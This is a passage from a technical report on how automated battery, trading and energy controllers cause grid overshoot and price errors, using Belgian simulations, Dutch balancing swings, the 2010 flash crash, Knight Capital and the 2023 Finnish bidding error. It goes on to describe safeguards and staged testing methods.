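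Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing, but that seems too strong, because there was almost no overshoot without randomness. However, the simulated companies started with different random preferences, which helped them to act differently from one another. Two copies of the same autobidder with the same settings and data would have no such differences, so they would respond or stay out together.

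For simplicity, the model also assumes that the two companies know the exact gain and loss, that the power station always fails at the start of a quarter-hour, and that the grid exchanges no power with its neighbors. The game measures how often an overshoot occurs but not how large it is. Since each company decides only once, the game also can't produce the switch to charging that leaves the grid short by 500 MW.

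### More batteries in Belgium

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) included the feedback between battery output and prices. The study added simulated batteries to Belgium's actual imbalance for every minute of 2023. Each minute, a simulated grid operator used the cheapest reserves that covered the imbalance and calculated a price. The batteries received this price after a delay and adjusted their output, which changed the next imbalance.

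Bruninx and colleagues gave each battery controller a fixed rule. The battery discharged at full power above one price, charged at full power below a lower one, and otherwise did nothing, within limits on its state of charge and number of cycles. They set these price thresholds using prices from 2022, and gave more cautious owners more extreme thresholds. The controllers did not learn, forecast or account for their own effect on the price.

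Adding batteries lowered balancing costs at first, with the largest saving, about 12.5%, at 200 MW. Costs then rose, and from 450 MW they exceeded their starting level. The increase came entirely from overshoots, which the grid operator had to correct with reserves. Profit per megawatt fell as the fleet grew, but owners were still making money when the fleet had begun to raise costs. Owners who respond to their own profits would therefore keep adding batteries past the point where they help.

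Quarter-hour settlement helps to explain this. As the simulated fleet grew, minute-by-minute imbalances became larger, but the quarter-hour averages hardly changed because surpluses and shortages canceled out. The difference can be large. If the two batteries in the opening example discharge for a total of nine minutes in a quarter-hour and charge for the other six, much of that activity cancels out in the average.

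| | Nine minutes of discharging | Six minutes of charging | Whole quarter-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from the batteries | 45 MWh | −30 MWh | 15 MWh |
| Imbalance | 100 MW surplus | 500 MW shortage | 140 MW average shortage |
| Reserve energy needed | 15 MWh downward | 50 MWh upward | 65 MWh |

Without the batteries, the grid operator would have needed 50 MWh of upward reserve. With them, it needs the same 50 MWh plus 15 MWh of downward reserve, and must cover a peak shortage of 500 MW instead of 200 MW. But the average shortage has fallen from 200 to 140 MW, so the batteries appear to have helped. At an imbalance price of €200 per MWh, the battery owners receive €3,000. If imbalances were settled every minute, at €200 per MWh during shortages and −€50 during surpluses, the same behavior would cost them €8,250.

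Bruninx and colleagues also tried two price formulas proposed by Elia, the Belgian grid operator. One smooths the jump at 25 MW. The other averages the prices of automatic and manual reserves by volume, which makes extreme prices rarer. Averaging gave the lowest costs with 300 MW of batteries or more, probably because milder prices triggered fewer responses. With fewer batteries, stronger price signals worked better. Under all three formulas, costs fell and then rose as batteries were added, so a better formula can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

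The 450 MW figure comes from a simplified model and is not a forecast for Belgium. It includes only batteries added to whatever equipment was already responding in 2023. The model leaves out reserves shared across borders and calculates the operator's response every minute, whereas Elia does so every four seconds. Its controllers are probably simpler than those a large owner would use. A controller that predicted its own effect on the price would sometimes hold back, although predicting what every other controller will do is harder.

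### The Dutch swings

The Netherlands has had this problem on a real grid. Its grid operator, TenneT, publishes the "balance delta", which shows how much balancing power it is using and at what price. The data are one-minute snapshots that appear a few minutes late, while settlement uses four-second results. Companies can use the data for passive balancing, which for years let TenneT manage with fewer reserves.

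In a March 2025 proposal to the energy regulator, Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch network companies, said that TenneT increasingly saw the grid swing quickly between surplus and shortage, mostly when the price for reducing supply was low. At a strongly negative price, a solar farm gains by switching off and a battery by charging. If both do so at once, a surplus becomes a shortage.

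One chart in the proposal shows swings of 1 GW between 8 and 10 a.m. on a single day. Measurements show four large sites switching on and off very quickly during the same two hours. The network companies thought weather was an unlikely cause because the sites switched at the same time.

The imbalance in each minute differed from the average for its quarter-hour by a mean of about 40 MW in November and December 2023 and about 60 MW in July and August 2024, an increase of 50%. The season may account for part of the increase, because there is far more solar power to switch off in summer than in winter.

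TenneT's automatic reserves couldn't keep up with batteries because they may take five minutes to reach full output, while a battery needs seconds. Suppose the grid is short by 200 MW and the reserves have reached 120 MW after three minutes. If batteries then discharge 200 MW at once, exactly the original shortage, the grid has a surplus of 120 MW until the reserves ramp down.

By November 2024, TenneT was warning that the swings "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent", in a market notice that Lips and Lens quote. On 3 December, it increased the publication delay from two minutes to five, intending the change to be temporary. It wanted to make the outcome of responding less certain so that fewer companies would respond. In February 2025, it told industry representatives that the swings had become somewhat smaller but were still too large to manage well.

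Lips and Lens argue that a longer delay could increase overshoots, because companies that still respond would do so later in the quarter-hour, when overshoots are more likely. In their simulations of learning companies under the Dutch rule, responding after five minutes instead of one raised the average overshoot rate by only about two percentage points. A modest drop in the number of companies responding could outweigh that increase. TenneT's observation suggests that this happened, but the evidence is weak because it covers only a few winter weeks with little sun.

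### The proposed limit on ramp rates

The March 2025 proposal would have slowed the response itself. Equipment that reacted to the balance delta could have changed its output by at most 20% of its capacity per minute, or by 100 MW per minute if its capacity was above 500 MW. Equipment that couldn't keep to this limit would not have been allowed to react. TenneT chose 20% because it matches the minimum speed of its automatic reserves. Existing rules required newer large generators to be able to limit their ramp rate this way, but not to actually do it.

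The network companies considered three other options:

- TenneT could stop publishing the balance delta. It would then lose the help of passive balancing and have to buy more reserves.
- It could buy faster reserves. These would take a long time to introduce and wouldn't fully stop the swings.
- It could accept the swings as normal for a grid with much renewable power. Other European operators were already complaining about the effect on frequency, and extreme cases could cause an emergency.

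Two trade associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, agreed that the swings were a problem but objected to the limit. They said it was unclear which companies were causing the swings, and that companies might not be able to adapt all their systems in time. They also said the grid should take advantage of fast equipment, for example through a new fast reserve, instead of making batteries behave like gas plants.

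They also doubted that the limit would last. The swings they described were 1 to 1.5 GW within a few minutes, and the amount of fast equipment was growing. At 20% a minute, 5 GW of batteries can still change their output by 1 GW every minute. TenneT replied that the priority was to keep the market from reacting faster than the reserves, because the swings would then reinforce themselves. This is a good argument for a limit, but a limit doesn't eliminate the overshoot caused by old data. In the earlier table, a 1,000 MW fleet limited to 20% a minute still overshoots by 400 MW with a two-minute delay.

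Enforcement was the hardest problem. The limit applied to a battery that reacted to the balance delta, but not to one that followed an instruction from the grid operator or corrected an imbalance in its owner's portfolio. A 100 MW battery that goes from zero to full power in ten seconds produces the same meter reading in all three cases. TenneT had already asked companies several times to limit themselves to 20%. Some had refused unless the limit became a formal rule, because their competitors might not comply.

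The network companies withdrew the proposal on 15 January 2026. Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026), the withdrawal letter, cites doubts about whether the limit could be enforced and carried out. The regulator, ACM, did not understand how the companies would check that equipment was reacting to the balance delta. The companies promise a broader proposal in 2026 that pays more attention to both problems.

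A limit that applies whatever the reason for the change would be much easier to check, because a meter is enough. But it would also slow down companies that are correcting their own imbalances, even though the imbalance price is supposed to encourage those corrections. VEMW, which represents large electricity users, had supported the original limit only on the condition that it covered just reactions to the balance delta.

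### What followed in 2026

Several Dutch balancing rules changed or came up for change in 2026, but the two described here don't directly limit how fast equipment reacts to the live price. ACM's *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 22 januari 2026* (2026) revised how TenneT calculates the reserves it must hold. In March, Netbeheer Nederland proposed a new timetable, including a trial run, for adding a scarcity charge to the imbalance price. TenneT had explained a year earlier that this charge was for large, long-lasting imbalances, so it would do little about swings that reverse within minutes.

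ACM's *Wijziging publicatietijdstip biedprijsladders balanceringsenergie* (2026), a draft decision of 4 September, concerns a different set of published data, the prices of reserve bids. TenneT publishes these prices a day ahead, but bidders can change them until 25 minutes before each quarter-hour. The regulator had seen bidding that didn't fit the market's design. It warned that, with more algorithmic trading, bidders could use the published prices to raise their own to just below the next bid, or to coordinate without an agreement. Under the draft, TenneT would publish the prices only after bids are final, starting on 1 April 2027. Companies would still have them at least five minutes before the quarter-hour starts, so they could continue to use them for passive balancing.

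According to Energie-Nederland, ACM also dropped the minimum and maximum ramp rates for storage after the association objected. The rule had required storage facilities of 1 to 50 MW to change their output by between 1% and 20% per minute.

Reversals became more frequent. TenneT had to correct the grid in both directions and settled at two prices in 17% of quarter-hours in 2024 and 27% in 2025, according to TenneT's Annual Market Update 2025, cited in Wampack's *aFRR pays better than passive imbalance. Here's how you can get started*. The longer publication delay applied for only the last four weeks of 2024, so it evidently didn't bring this share down.

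That doesn't show the delay failed. Wampack reports two causes: fast equipment that reacts to the same price, and closer links with PICASSO, a European platform through which grid operators share automatic reserves. The figures don't separate their effects. The measure also counts how often the direction changed, not how large the swings were, so it could rise even if the largest swings shrank.

### Which controllers caused the swings

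The 2025 proposal does not identify the four sites or the software that ran them. The trade associations wrote that many renewable plants and batteries had recently started passive balancing and could change their output very quickly. At the February 2025 meeting, they said nobody knew exactly where the swings came from. Some of the equipment may have used forecasts or machine learning, but there is no public evidence of it.

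Simple rules can cause these swings. The Belgian batteries overshot while following only two price thresholds, and a solar farm that switches off below a certain price follows just one. Even routines that ignore the price can disturb a grid if many batteries run them at the same time. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Mystery of 60-Second Fluctuations in Power Grids Solved* reports that a brief spike in electricity demand every minute comes from regular power checks by large batteries.

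Old data contributes to overshoot, but overshoot is still a specification failure when the owner profits from it. In the quarter-hour that earns €3,000, a controller with perfect forecasts of the price and the other battery's behaviour could still add to the overshoot, because its objective includes what the owner receives for the quarter-hour but not the reserves the grid operator uses in each minute.

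### Ways to prevent overshoot

A designer can make the controller respond in small steps. Suppose the two batteries each add a quarter of the remaining shortage to their output, then wait until the published data include the change. Their combined output goes from 0 to 100, 150 and 175 MW and approaches 200 MW without overshooting. But if ten batteries follow the same rule, the first step adds 500 MW and the second removes 750 MW. The safe step size depends on how many others are responding, which an individual owner doesn't know. The grid operator could estimate the total response and publish it.

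An owner who raises output in small steps also loses most of the high-price revenue to competitors who jump to full power. Some Dutch companies gave this as their reason for refusing a voluntary limit. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that the grid operator could require equipment to respond in a certain pattern or penalize it for contributing to large overshoots. A penalty would need minute-by-minute data, but unlike the Dutch proposal, it wouldn't require anyone to prove why a battery changed its output.

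Shorter settlement periods would have a similar effect, since an owner could no longer offset a harmful minute with a helpful one. The Dutch trade associations considered five-minute settlement but listed it among the options that were unrealistic or would take too long to introduce.

Faster data would let controllers stop sooner. TenneT agreed at the February 2025 meeting that publishing the imbalance in real time should in principle prevent overshoot. It refused to publish it in real time because companies could then create an imbalance on purpose when that paid better. It was considering smaller changes, such as publishing every 30 seconds, reporting how strongly the grid was swinging, or suspending publication during swings.

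Withholding the data altogether would not end passive balancing. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) found in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* that it occurs even where the law prohibits it, because any imbalance price creates an incentive. Without published data, the companies that continue are likely to be large and have good forecasts, and others would take positions almost at random.

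Lips and Lens recommend a communication channel so that companies can take turns. In their game, this would remove overshoots and raise both companies' profits. In practice, competitors would be coordinating when each supplies power, so a regulator already worried about tacit coordination would want the grid operator to assign the turns.

The reserve market already works much like this. A battery that sells automatic reserve follows a signal that TenneT can update every four seconds. In the opening example, TenneT would request 200 MW in total, perhaps 100 MW from each battery, and reduce the request as the shortage ended. TenneT has been making this market easier to enter. It has shortened commitments from a full day to four hours and plans to base penalties on the energy a company fails to deliver.

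Whether owners move to the reserve market depends on what it pays. In early 2025, the trade associations warned that reserves might earn less than passive balancing because they use less of a battery's energy in each quarter-hour. Wampack's simulation for July 2025 to June 2026 found up to 69% more profit from the reserve market, but this was for the output that one reference solar plant gives up, not for a battery. Wampack's company also sells the device that connects such plants to the market. If reserves pay better, owners of large batteries and solar farms have a reason to switch even without a limit on their ramp rate. Equipment that can't meet the reserve market's requirements would still have only the live price to follow.

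## Handling wrong inputs and extreme prices

The Dutch batteries and solar farms reacted to prices that were correct, though a few minutes old. A wrong input can also cause harm. Suppose the price feed of the 100 MW example battery misplaces a decimal point, so that €45 per MWh arrives as €450. The controller discharges at full power for an hour and sells 100 MWh at €45 per MWh that would have earned €120 per MWh in the evening, which costs the owner €7,500. The battery's rating limited the response to 100 MW.

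A trade has no such ceiling. Suppose an electricity supplier's customers will use 60 MW and a wind farm under contract will produce 6 MW, so the supplier's software buys the other 54 MW. If the wind forecast arrives in kilowatts and the software reads it as megawatts, it calculates that the wind farm will produce 6,000 MW and offers to sell 5,940 MW. A correct forecast would have prevented this, so by the earlier test it is an input error and not a specification failure. But the damage is so large only because nobody limited the software's offers to what a supplier of this size could plausibly sell.

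Other controllers can then amplify the error, because they use the resulting price or trading volume as an input of their own.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known example of this amplification is a stock market crash in which the inputs were correct. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was 9.1% below its opening level, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures, published a joint report on the crash that September.

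It traced the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to passages reproduced by TraderPlanet, the company used a program that aimed to sell, each minute, 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next.

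High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. As CNNMoney (2010) reports, the program responded to rising volume by sending more sell orders. Its own sales were part of that volume, and so was any later resale of the same contracts. If V is the volume in one minute, B is everyone else's ordinary trading and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within a minute, the next minute's volume is

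B + 0.09 · m · V

With B at 20,000 and m at 1, the program's sales settle at about 2,000 contracts a minute. With m at 5, they settle at about 3,300. If m is above 11, volume and sales both grow until the program runs out of contracts. Posner cites a press account that a sale of this size usually took five hours, an average of 250 contracts a minute. This one took 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 a minute.

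This was a specification failure. The program followed a fixed rule that people had chosen, and the volume figures were accurate. The rule used volume as a proxy for how many buyers wanted to hold the contracts, but volume became a poor proxy when traders were passing the same contracts around. A minimum price would have halted the sale however high the volume was.

How much of the crash the program caused is disputed. Waddell & Reed, the seller, said in a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-Minis during the sell-off, and that the price rose during its sale. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and a 20-minute sale could have covered both the fall and part of the recovery. But Euromoney's *Securities trading* found people in the industry who were unconvinced by the official explanation,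 and the regulators described a market already under stress. The explanation of how the program could push prices down holds even if other sellers contributed more to the fall.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost money on 1 August 2012 because its software was broken, whereas the 2010 program had done what its users asked. While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and made over 4 million trades, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. UNSW CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that a coding defect had left the software unable to detect when it had filled an order.

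Knight also had no working automatic stop for its orders. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes a risk monitor that was not connected to order entry, so orders continued while staff searched for the fault. The firm lost $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the loss grew evenly, an automatic stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

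### The mistaken bid in Finland

On 23 November 2023, the energy company Kinect Energy made an error much like the supplier's in the opening example. According to Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin*, which draws on the company's explanation to the Finnish regulator, a human error multiplied a wind farm's forecast by 1,000. A stand-in trader, unaware of the error, sent the resulting bid to the Nord Pool exchange. Kinect had meant to buy electricity for the next day, but the bid offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW across all hours, about half of Finland's expected generation. The published explanation leaves out exactly how the error arose, so software's role is unclear.

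The bid was at −€500 per MWh, the lowest price the auction allowed. Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023) reports that the Finnish price was −€500 from 2 p.m. to midnight on 24 November and averaged −€203 over the day, compared with €35 across the Nordic region.

The grid risked a shortage, although the price signaled a huge surplus. Kinect had sold power it did not have, and its bid had displaced power stations that could have supplied it. In an information note, *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (Council of the European Union, 2023), the Finnish government described fears that generators would shut down and that Kinect would walk away from its commitments. Neither happened. The grid operator, Fingrid, asked generators to sell in the intraday market, and Kinect bought back nearly everything. Argus' *Finland probes investigation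 into bidding error* (2023) reported 108.1 GWh of intraday trades for that Friday, at hourly averages of roughly €23–77 per MWh, compared with 9.5 GWh for the day before. Argus put Kinect's loss at about €36.7 million, while Suomenmaa mentions reports of about €50 million.

Fingrid's *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023) asked consumers to ignore the cheap electricity, but many evidently did not. Suomenmaa reports that consumption rose to its highest level of the year that day, though freezing weather probably contributed. On Friday afternoon, Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) described the system as well balanced, with consumption slightly above normal and rising towards the evening. None of these accounts separates chargers and heaters that responded automatically from people who chose to use more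 electricity.

The price of −€500 per MWh applied to households whose contracts follow the day-ahead price. They were credited 50 cents per kWh before taxes and network charges, so a controller that minimized the bill would have used as much electricity as it could. If 100,000 cars had started charging at 7.4 kW, they would have added 740 MW, or about 7% of Finnish consumption, when the country was already short of power and buying it back. The operator of a large battery trading in the intraday market had no such incentive, because it would have paid the intraday price for any extra energy.

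Europe has a procedure for adjusting the auction's price limits when prices come close to them. The false Finnish price also triggered that procedure's month-long observation period, according to *Harmonized Minimum and Maximum Clearing Price* (2023), a notice from the Irish exchange SEMOpx.

### The partial decoupling of June 2024

Missing data can move prices as much as wrong data. Europe's day-ahead auction normally uses market coupling, which pools orders from several exchanges and allocates the capacity of cross-border lines in the same calculation. On the morning of 25 June 2024, a software upgrade made the trading system of one exchange, EPEX SPOT, unavailable. The exchange deactivated the upgrade, but customers still had trouble connecting, and the deadline for its orders passed at 13:05. According to the official report, SDAC (2024), the common calculation went ahead without EPEX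 SPOT's orders from central western Europe and Poland, and EPEX SPOT held its own auctions there. The Nordic and Baltic countries ran a separate regional auction.

Germany, France and their neighbors therefore had two day-ahead prices for the same hours. EPEX SPOT's auctions ran without cross-border capacity, which can accentuate price peaks, according to its *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024). Bloomberg's *Epex Advised to Improve Back-Up Plan After IT Glitch* (2024) reports that German prices rose by 550%. The error also threatened to affect futures contracts, because the futures exchange EEX settles contracts against day-ahead prices. EEX had to review whether those prices were suitable (EEX, 2024).

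SDAC reports no grid security problems anywhere in Europe, but planned flows did change. In replacement auctions, companies won up to 600 MW of hourly capacity on the cable from Norway to Germany but declared that they would use at most 125 MW. Neither official account records whether batteries or other automated equipment responded to the price spike.

### How far the stock market comparison holds

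The 2010 program received a new volume figure every minute, so it could react to trading that it had caused. A day-ahead auction prevents this loop by collecting all bids before calculating a single result. Price limits also contain losses. Ten hours at −€500 cost Kinect about €29 million, and a floor of −€5,000 could have raised that to €290 million. People also had time to act, because Fingrid published its appeal at 20:04 on Thursday, 18 hours before the first hour at −€500.

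With a single result, a mistake can last all day. The exchanges refused to correct the Finnish price, and Finland asked the European Commission to allow and require exchanges to correct obvious errors. That would help in a case this extreme, but the exchange would have to recognize the error before companies acted on the result. In October 2024, the Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) found that Nord Pool had not broken its obligations, and said the lessons would be used in revising European market rules.

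Electricity markets become more like the stock market closer to delivery. Australia's auctions clear every five minutes, and Dutch batteries can follow a price that changes by the minute. Even correct prices can cause swings in these markets.

Electricity trades are also harder to undo than share trades, which an exchange can cancel. If a false price of €1,000 empties the example battery at 17:00, canceling the trade returns the money but not the 200 MWh, so the battery has nothing to supply in a real shortage at 19:00. However, the battery can sell at full power for only two hours, whereas Knight's software could have kept trading until the firm ran out of money.

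### Plausibility checks

The first safeguard is to compare a number with what is normal or possible before the controller acts on it. This check has a serious weakness when applied to prices, because real prices can be more extreme than false ones.

| Date | Market | Price per MWh | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2023 | Finland, day-ahead | −€500 | Mistaken bid |
| 5 January 2024 | Finland, day-ahead | €1,900 | Long cold spell and low supply |
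| November–December 2024 | Germany, day-ahead | €936 | Little wind or sun |
| 16 June 2025 | Finland, balancing energy | −€10,000 | Large surplus at night |

The last three come from Fingrid (2024), the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur and Fingrid's *Significant Surplus in Finland's Electricity System During the Night* (2025). A filter that rejected every price above €400 or below −€400 would have caught the mistaken bid but also blocked the three real signals. On 5 January 2024, it would have kept a full 100 MW battery idle for an hour when discharging was worth €190,000 and Finland needed the power. Batteries earn much of their money at such moments. Heynes (2026) reports in *South Australia hits AU$20,300/MWh price cap twice in one evening* that the price reached its cap of A$20,300 twice on the evening of 21 June 2026, and the region's batteries took in A$324,000.

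Checking the controller's own bids works better. Kinect's offer nearly equaled the peak output of all Finland's wind turbines that winter, and no small company could have delivered it. Such a check may wrongly block a bid from a supplier that has just signed a large customer, but a phone call can resolve that.

Someone must also act on the warning. The Norwegian regulator noted in its *Request for information* (2023) that five months before the error, Nord Pool had described a check that compares bids with previous days. The regulator asked whether Nord Pool had noticed the bid in time. If the check did raise a warning, nobody stopped the bid.

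Mistakes that make money are easier to miss. An error in trading software at Synergy, a state-owned company in Western Australia, inflated the offers of its 100 MW Kwinana battery over eight months from late 2023. Energy-Storage.News' *Synergy fined AU$1.2 million over Kwinana battery software error* reports that this raised wholesale costs by about A$9.5 million and earned Synergy about A$850,000. The regulator accepted that the error was unintentional. According to RenewEconomy's *Big battery owner slapped with hefty fine for pushing up power prices*, the battery had been charging at around A$250 per MWh when cheaper hours were available. That would be a bad trade for a battery alone, but Synergy's power stations earned more from the high price, so a check only for company-wide losses would have missed the error.

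European regulators can treat a mistaken order as market manipulation, which gives companies a reason to pay for checks. Aviv's *REMIT fine in Lithuania* (2026) reports that Lithuania fined its grid operator €21,500 over an erroneous sell order. In April 2026, the Finnish regulator proposed a €9.25 million fine for an unnamed company's erroneous orders, according to Energy Trading Regulation's *REMIT Fine in Finland* (2026).

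### Limits on volume and rate of change

A volume limit reduces the damage from errors that a plausibility check misses. The battery's owner can forbid the controller to sell more than 100 MW for any period, or to trade more than 400 MWh in an hour. Knight's software could have made a similar check by comparing the shares it had traded with the 212 orders it was supposed to fill.

The same limit can also stop a company from correcting an error. The day after its mistake, Kinect needed to buy far more electricity than it normally traded, and a cap based on its usual volume would have blocked the purchase. The cap should therefore apply only to trades that increase what the company owes or holds, so that it can still reduce its exposure.

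Limiting how fast a battery's output can change protects the grid when a false price arrives. If the controller can change output by only 10 MW a minute, a price that is wrong for two minutes moves the battery by 20 MW instead of 100 MW. The limit also slows the response to a real shortage. Services that respond to the grid's frequency need an exemption, because the buyer pays for speed and the battery measures frequency on site.

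### Expiry of old data

If a price feed freezes at €400, the last number still looks normal. A controller that keeps using it will discharge the example battery for two hours until it is empty. If prices expire after 15 minutes, the controller stops after discharging 25 MWh.

Fingrid's *Disturbance in mFRR Energy Market Messaging* (2026) describes one such interruption in March 2026, when a fault disrupted bids and activations for manual reserves for more than 19 hours. The right expiry time depends on the data. Day-ahead prices remain valid until delivery. A three-minute limit on Dutch balancing data would reject all of it, because TenneT publishes it with a five-minute delay.

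### A second price source

Comparing two markets would have exposed the Finnish error, because the day-ahead price was −€500 while intraday trades averaged €23 or more. In Germany in June 2024, comparing markets would have raised an alarm but not shown which price to use, because both prices were valid and the one that applied depended on where a company had traded.

A second price feed cannot reveal an error in the official figure if both feeds repeat that figure. Fingrid's *Error in imbalance pricing* reports that a configuration error reversed a sign in the calculation from 6 May to 25 August. This made imbalance prices too low in fewer than 5% of quarter-hours, and Fingrid arranged corrected invoices. Only a company that recalculated the price from the underlying reserve data could have found the error.

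A controller that stops whenever two prices differ would also miss much of its ordinary trading. The example battery earned €5,500 by trading on the difference between day-ahead and intraday prices. The alarm should respond only to gaps far outside the usual range, and even then the controller may only need to trade smaller volumes until someone has checked the prices.

### A default action

When a check fails, the controller still has to act. Europe's auction goes ahead by default without the missing orders. In June 2024, this gave the other exchanges a result the same afternoon but also led to the German price spike. The intraday auctions work similarly. SIDC (2025) records an automatic partial decoupling of an auction for delivery on 1 February 2025, after a technical fault kept one exchange from producing its orders.

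Switching off is a poor default for a battery in the middle of a delivery. Suppose the example battery has sold 100 MW from 18:00 to 20:00 and its price feed fails at 18:30. If it stops, the grid loses 100 MW at once and the owner is 150 MWh short. The battery can instead make no further trades, deliver what it has already sold, and go idle at 20:00. It doesn't need a new price to do this. This prevents a sudden loss of power, but the battery can't help if a real shortage develops later in the evening.

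A controller should finish its schedule only if the schedule is sound. One that had made Kinect's mistake would have sold 5,787 MW that it could not deliver. Its default in that case must be to stop selling and call a person with the authority to buy the power back.

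## Testing a controller before it runs real equipment

An owner can find many faults before a controller has access to a battery or a market account. No single test catches them all, so each stage below tests something the earlier stages don't.

| Stage | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| Replay of past prices | The controller sells energy the battery doesn't hold, or uses a price before its publication |
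| Simulator in which the controller moves the price | The owner earns more by worsening a shortage or holding back supply |
| Many copies together | Peaks or overshoots grow with the number of copies |
| Changed market rules | Most of the profit disappears, or the software stops working |
| Missing or late data | The controller trades on a false number, or its output swings |
| Real equipment at limited power | The equipment responds differently from the simulation |

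### What replay hides

Replay runs the controller on recorded prices and adds up what it would have earned. This takes little effort and catches simple errors, such as a wrong sign or code that allots 96 quarter-hours to the spring day when the clocks change, which has only 92. Replay is also realistic for a single home, because one 7 kW charger doesn't noticeably change the national price.

A large battery changes the price. Suppose we test the controller of one of the two 150 MW batteries from the overshoot example by replaying a quarter-hour of shortage with a recorded price of €200 per MWh. In the replay, the battery discharges for all 15 minutes and earns €7,500. With both batteries in the market and late data, each earned only €1,500 because it spent six of those minutes charging. Replay makes the controller look five times as profitable as it is and doesn't show the overshoot.

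Replaying recorded prices doesn't reveal withheld supply either. The battery that discharged at 50 MW instead of 100 MW kept the price at €70 instead of €20, but in replay the price is the same at either output. A learning agent may not withhold supply during replay, because doing so only lowers its revenue. If it keeps learning after launch, it can discover that its output affects the real price.

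### A market that responds

The second stage needs a simulator that recalculates the price from the controller's bids. One way is to rerun past auctions, as Eschenbaum did for Australia, but this keeps rivals' bids fixed, so it can't show how they would react. Modeling the rivals adds their reactions but requires more assumptions, which could be wrong.

The tester can then settle the controller's actions a second time, at the price the market would have had without the battery. The 10 MW battery that charged in the worst minute of a shortage earned €1,083. At the undisturbed price of €100 per MWh, the same actions earn €217, less than the €250 from helping throughout, so the battery profited by moving the price. Detecting withholding requires a different comparison, because a withholding battery would earn more at the undisturbed price. The tester can run a second controller that treats the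 price as given, and check whether customers pay more under the controller being tested.

The simulator also needs checking, because an optimizer will exploit its mistakes. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) had to add a constraint to their benchmark to stop the simulated home from importing and exporting power at the same time. The home received 5 pence per kWh for exported power, and the import price sometimes fell below that. Otherwise, at an import price of 2 pence, the optimizer could have earned 3 pence per kWh without doing anything useful.

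In the third stage, the tester adds copies of the controller until results get worse, and records the fleet size when they do. In the Belgian simulation, batteries raised balancing costs only once the fleet was large, so a test with one battery would have shown only the benefit. The tester should try both a fleet of identical copies, which react at the same moment, and a fleet that mixes them with other controllers.

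A tester can find out where a controller's profit comes from by changing the market rules. In the Californian example, the new compensation formula cut income from early sales from $24,000 to $6,000. If a controller's profit falls that sharply, it probably came from the formula. The tester should also vary market conditions. Lotfi and colleagues tested their language model bidders only with balanced supply and demand and with each household fixed as a buyer or a seller, so the results don't show what these bidders would do in a week with little sun.

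### Missing and late data

*CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira et al., 2026) describes a simulator for groups of buildings with solar panels, batteries and electric cars that can reproduce such faults. It can remove or distort a meter reading, bias a forecast, drop a command or make a battery unavailable. In the paper's example, a missing reading reaches the controller as −9999. If the controller treats this as a real reading, it will register a huge export of power from the building and may charge every battery to absorb it.

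Fonseca and colleagues ran the same controller for a week with and without four faults, which lasted 20 hours in total. While storage commands were being lost, the community's net consumption averaged 25 kWh per hour higher. But over the whole week, the faults added only about 1% to grid imports and 0.4% to cost, relative to a reference controller, and didn't change the peak. The tester therefore has to examine the hours with faults separately.

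The effect of late data also needs to be tested in a simulated market where prices respond to the controller. When a test replays recorded prices, a five-minute delay only makes the controller react late. It can't cause an overshoot, because those prices don't change with the controller's output.

### Measures outside the reward

A controller's own objective is a poor test of it, because a specification failure by definition scores well on that objective. The tester needs measures the controller isn't rewarded for, and three of them cover much of the harm in the earlier cases:

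- peak load on the local transformer and cables
- the largest swing within a quarter-hour, as well as the average
- undelivered reserve, the gap between what the battery promised and what it supplies when called

Fonseca and colleagues' comparison of rule-based controllers shows why the first is necessary. Over a simulated year, a controller that responded simply to prices cut the community's electricity cost from €28,700 to €24,400 but raised its peak from 104.7 to 121.4 kW. A more elaborate controller cut the cost to €22,300 and kept the peak at about its original level. But it let cars leave with less than the minimum charge on about 170 of 2,757 departures, which never happened under the original controller.

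The peak also depends on how often the simulator measures load. Fonseca and colleagues took one year of artificial data and averaged it over different intervals. The highest load was 96.8 kW in hourly data, 188.2 kW in quarter-hourly data and 281.5 kW in 15-second data, although the total energy was the same. Quarter-hourly data may be adequate for a transformer, which can tolerate 15 seconds above its rating, but they would miss a swing that upsets the grid's frequency.

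Undelivered reserve stays at zero if the simulated grid operator never calls on the reserve. The simulator should therefore call on it at random times, including just after the battery has had a chance to sell its charge at a profit.

A tester should also record the controller's commands before any filter corrects them. In Fonseca and colleagues' comparison, one older car-charging controller's commands exceeded the buildings' power limits by 49.5 MWh a year, and the simulator cut them back. In a building without such a filter, those commands could trip a fuse.

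These measures become less useful once developers use them to train or choose controllers. If a developer adds peak load to the reward, or trains 100 controllers and keeps the one with the lowest peak, the chosen controller may score well because of a quirk in the simulator. Developers should keep at least one measure and some simulated days unused until the final check.

### How much a clean record proves

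Suppose a controller gets through 365 independent simulated days without a failure. If it fails with probability p on any day, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁶⁵. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁶⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.8%

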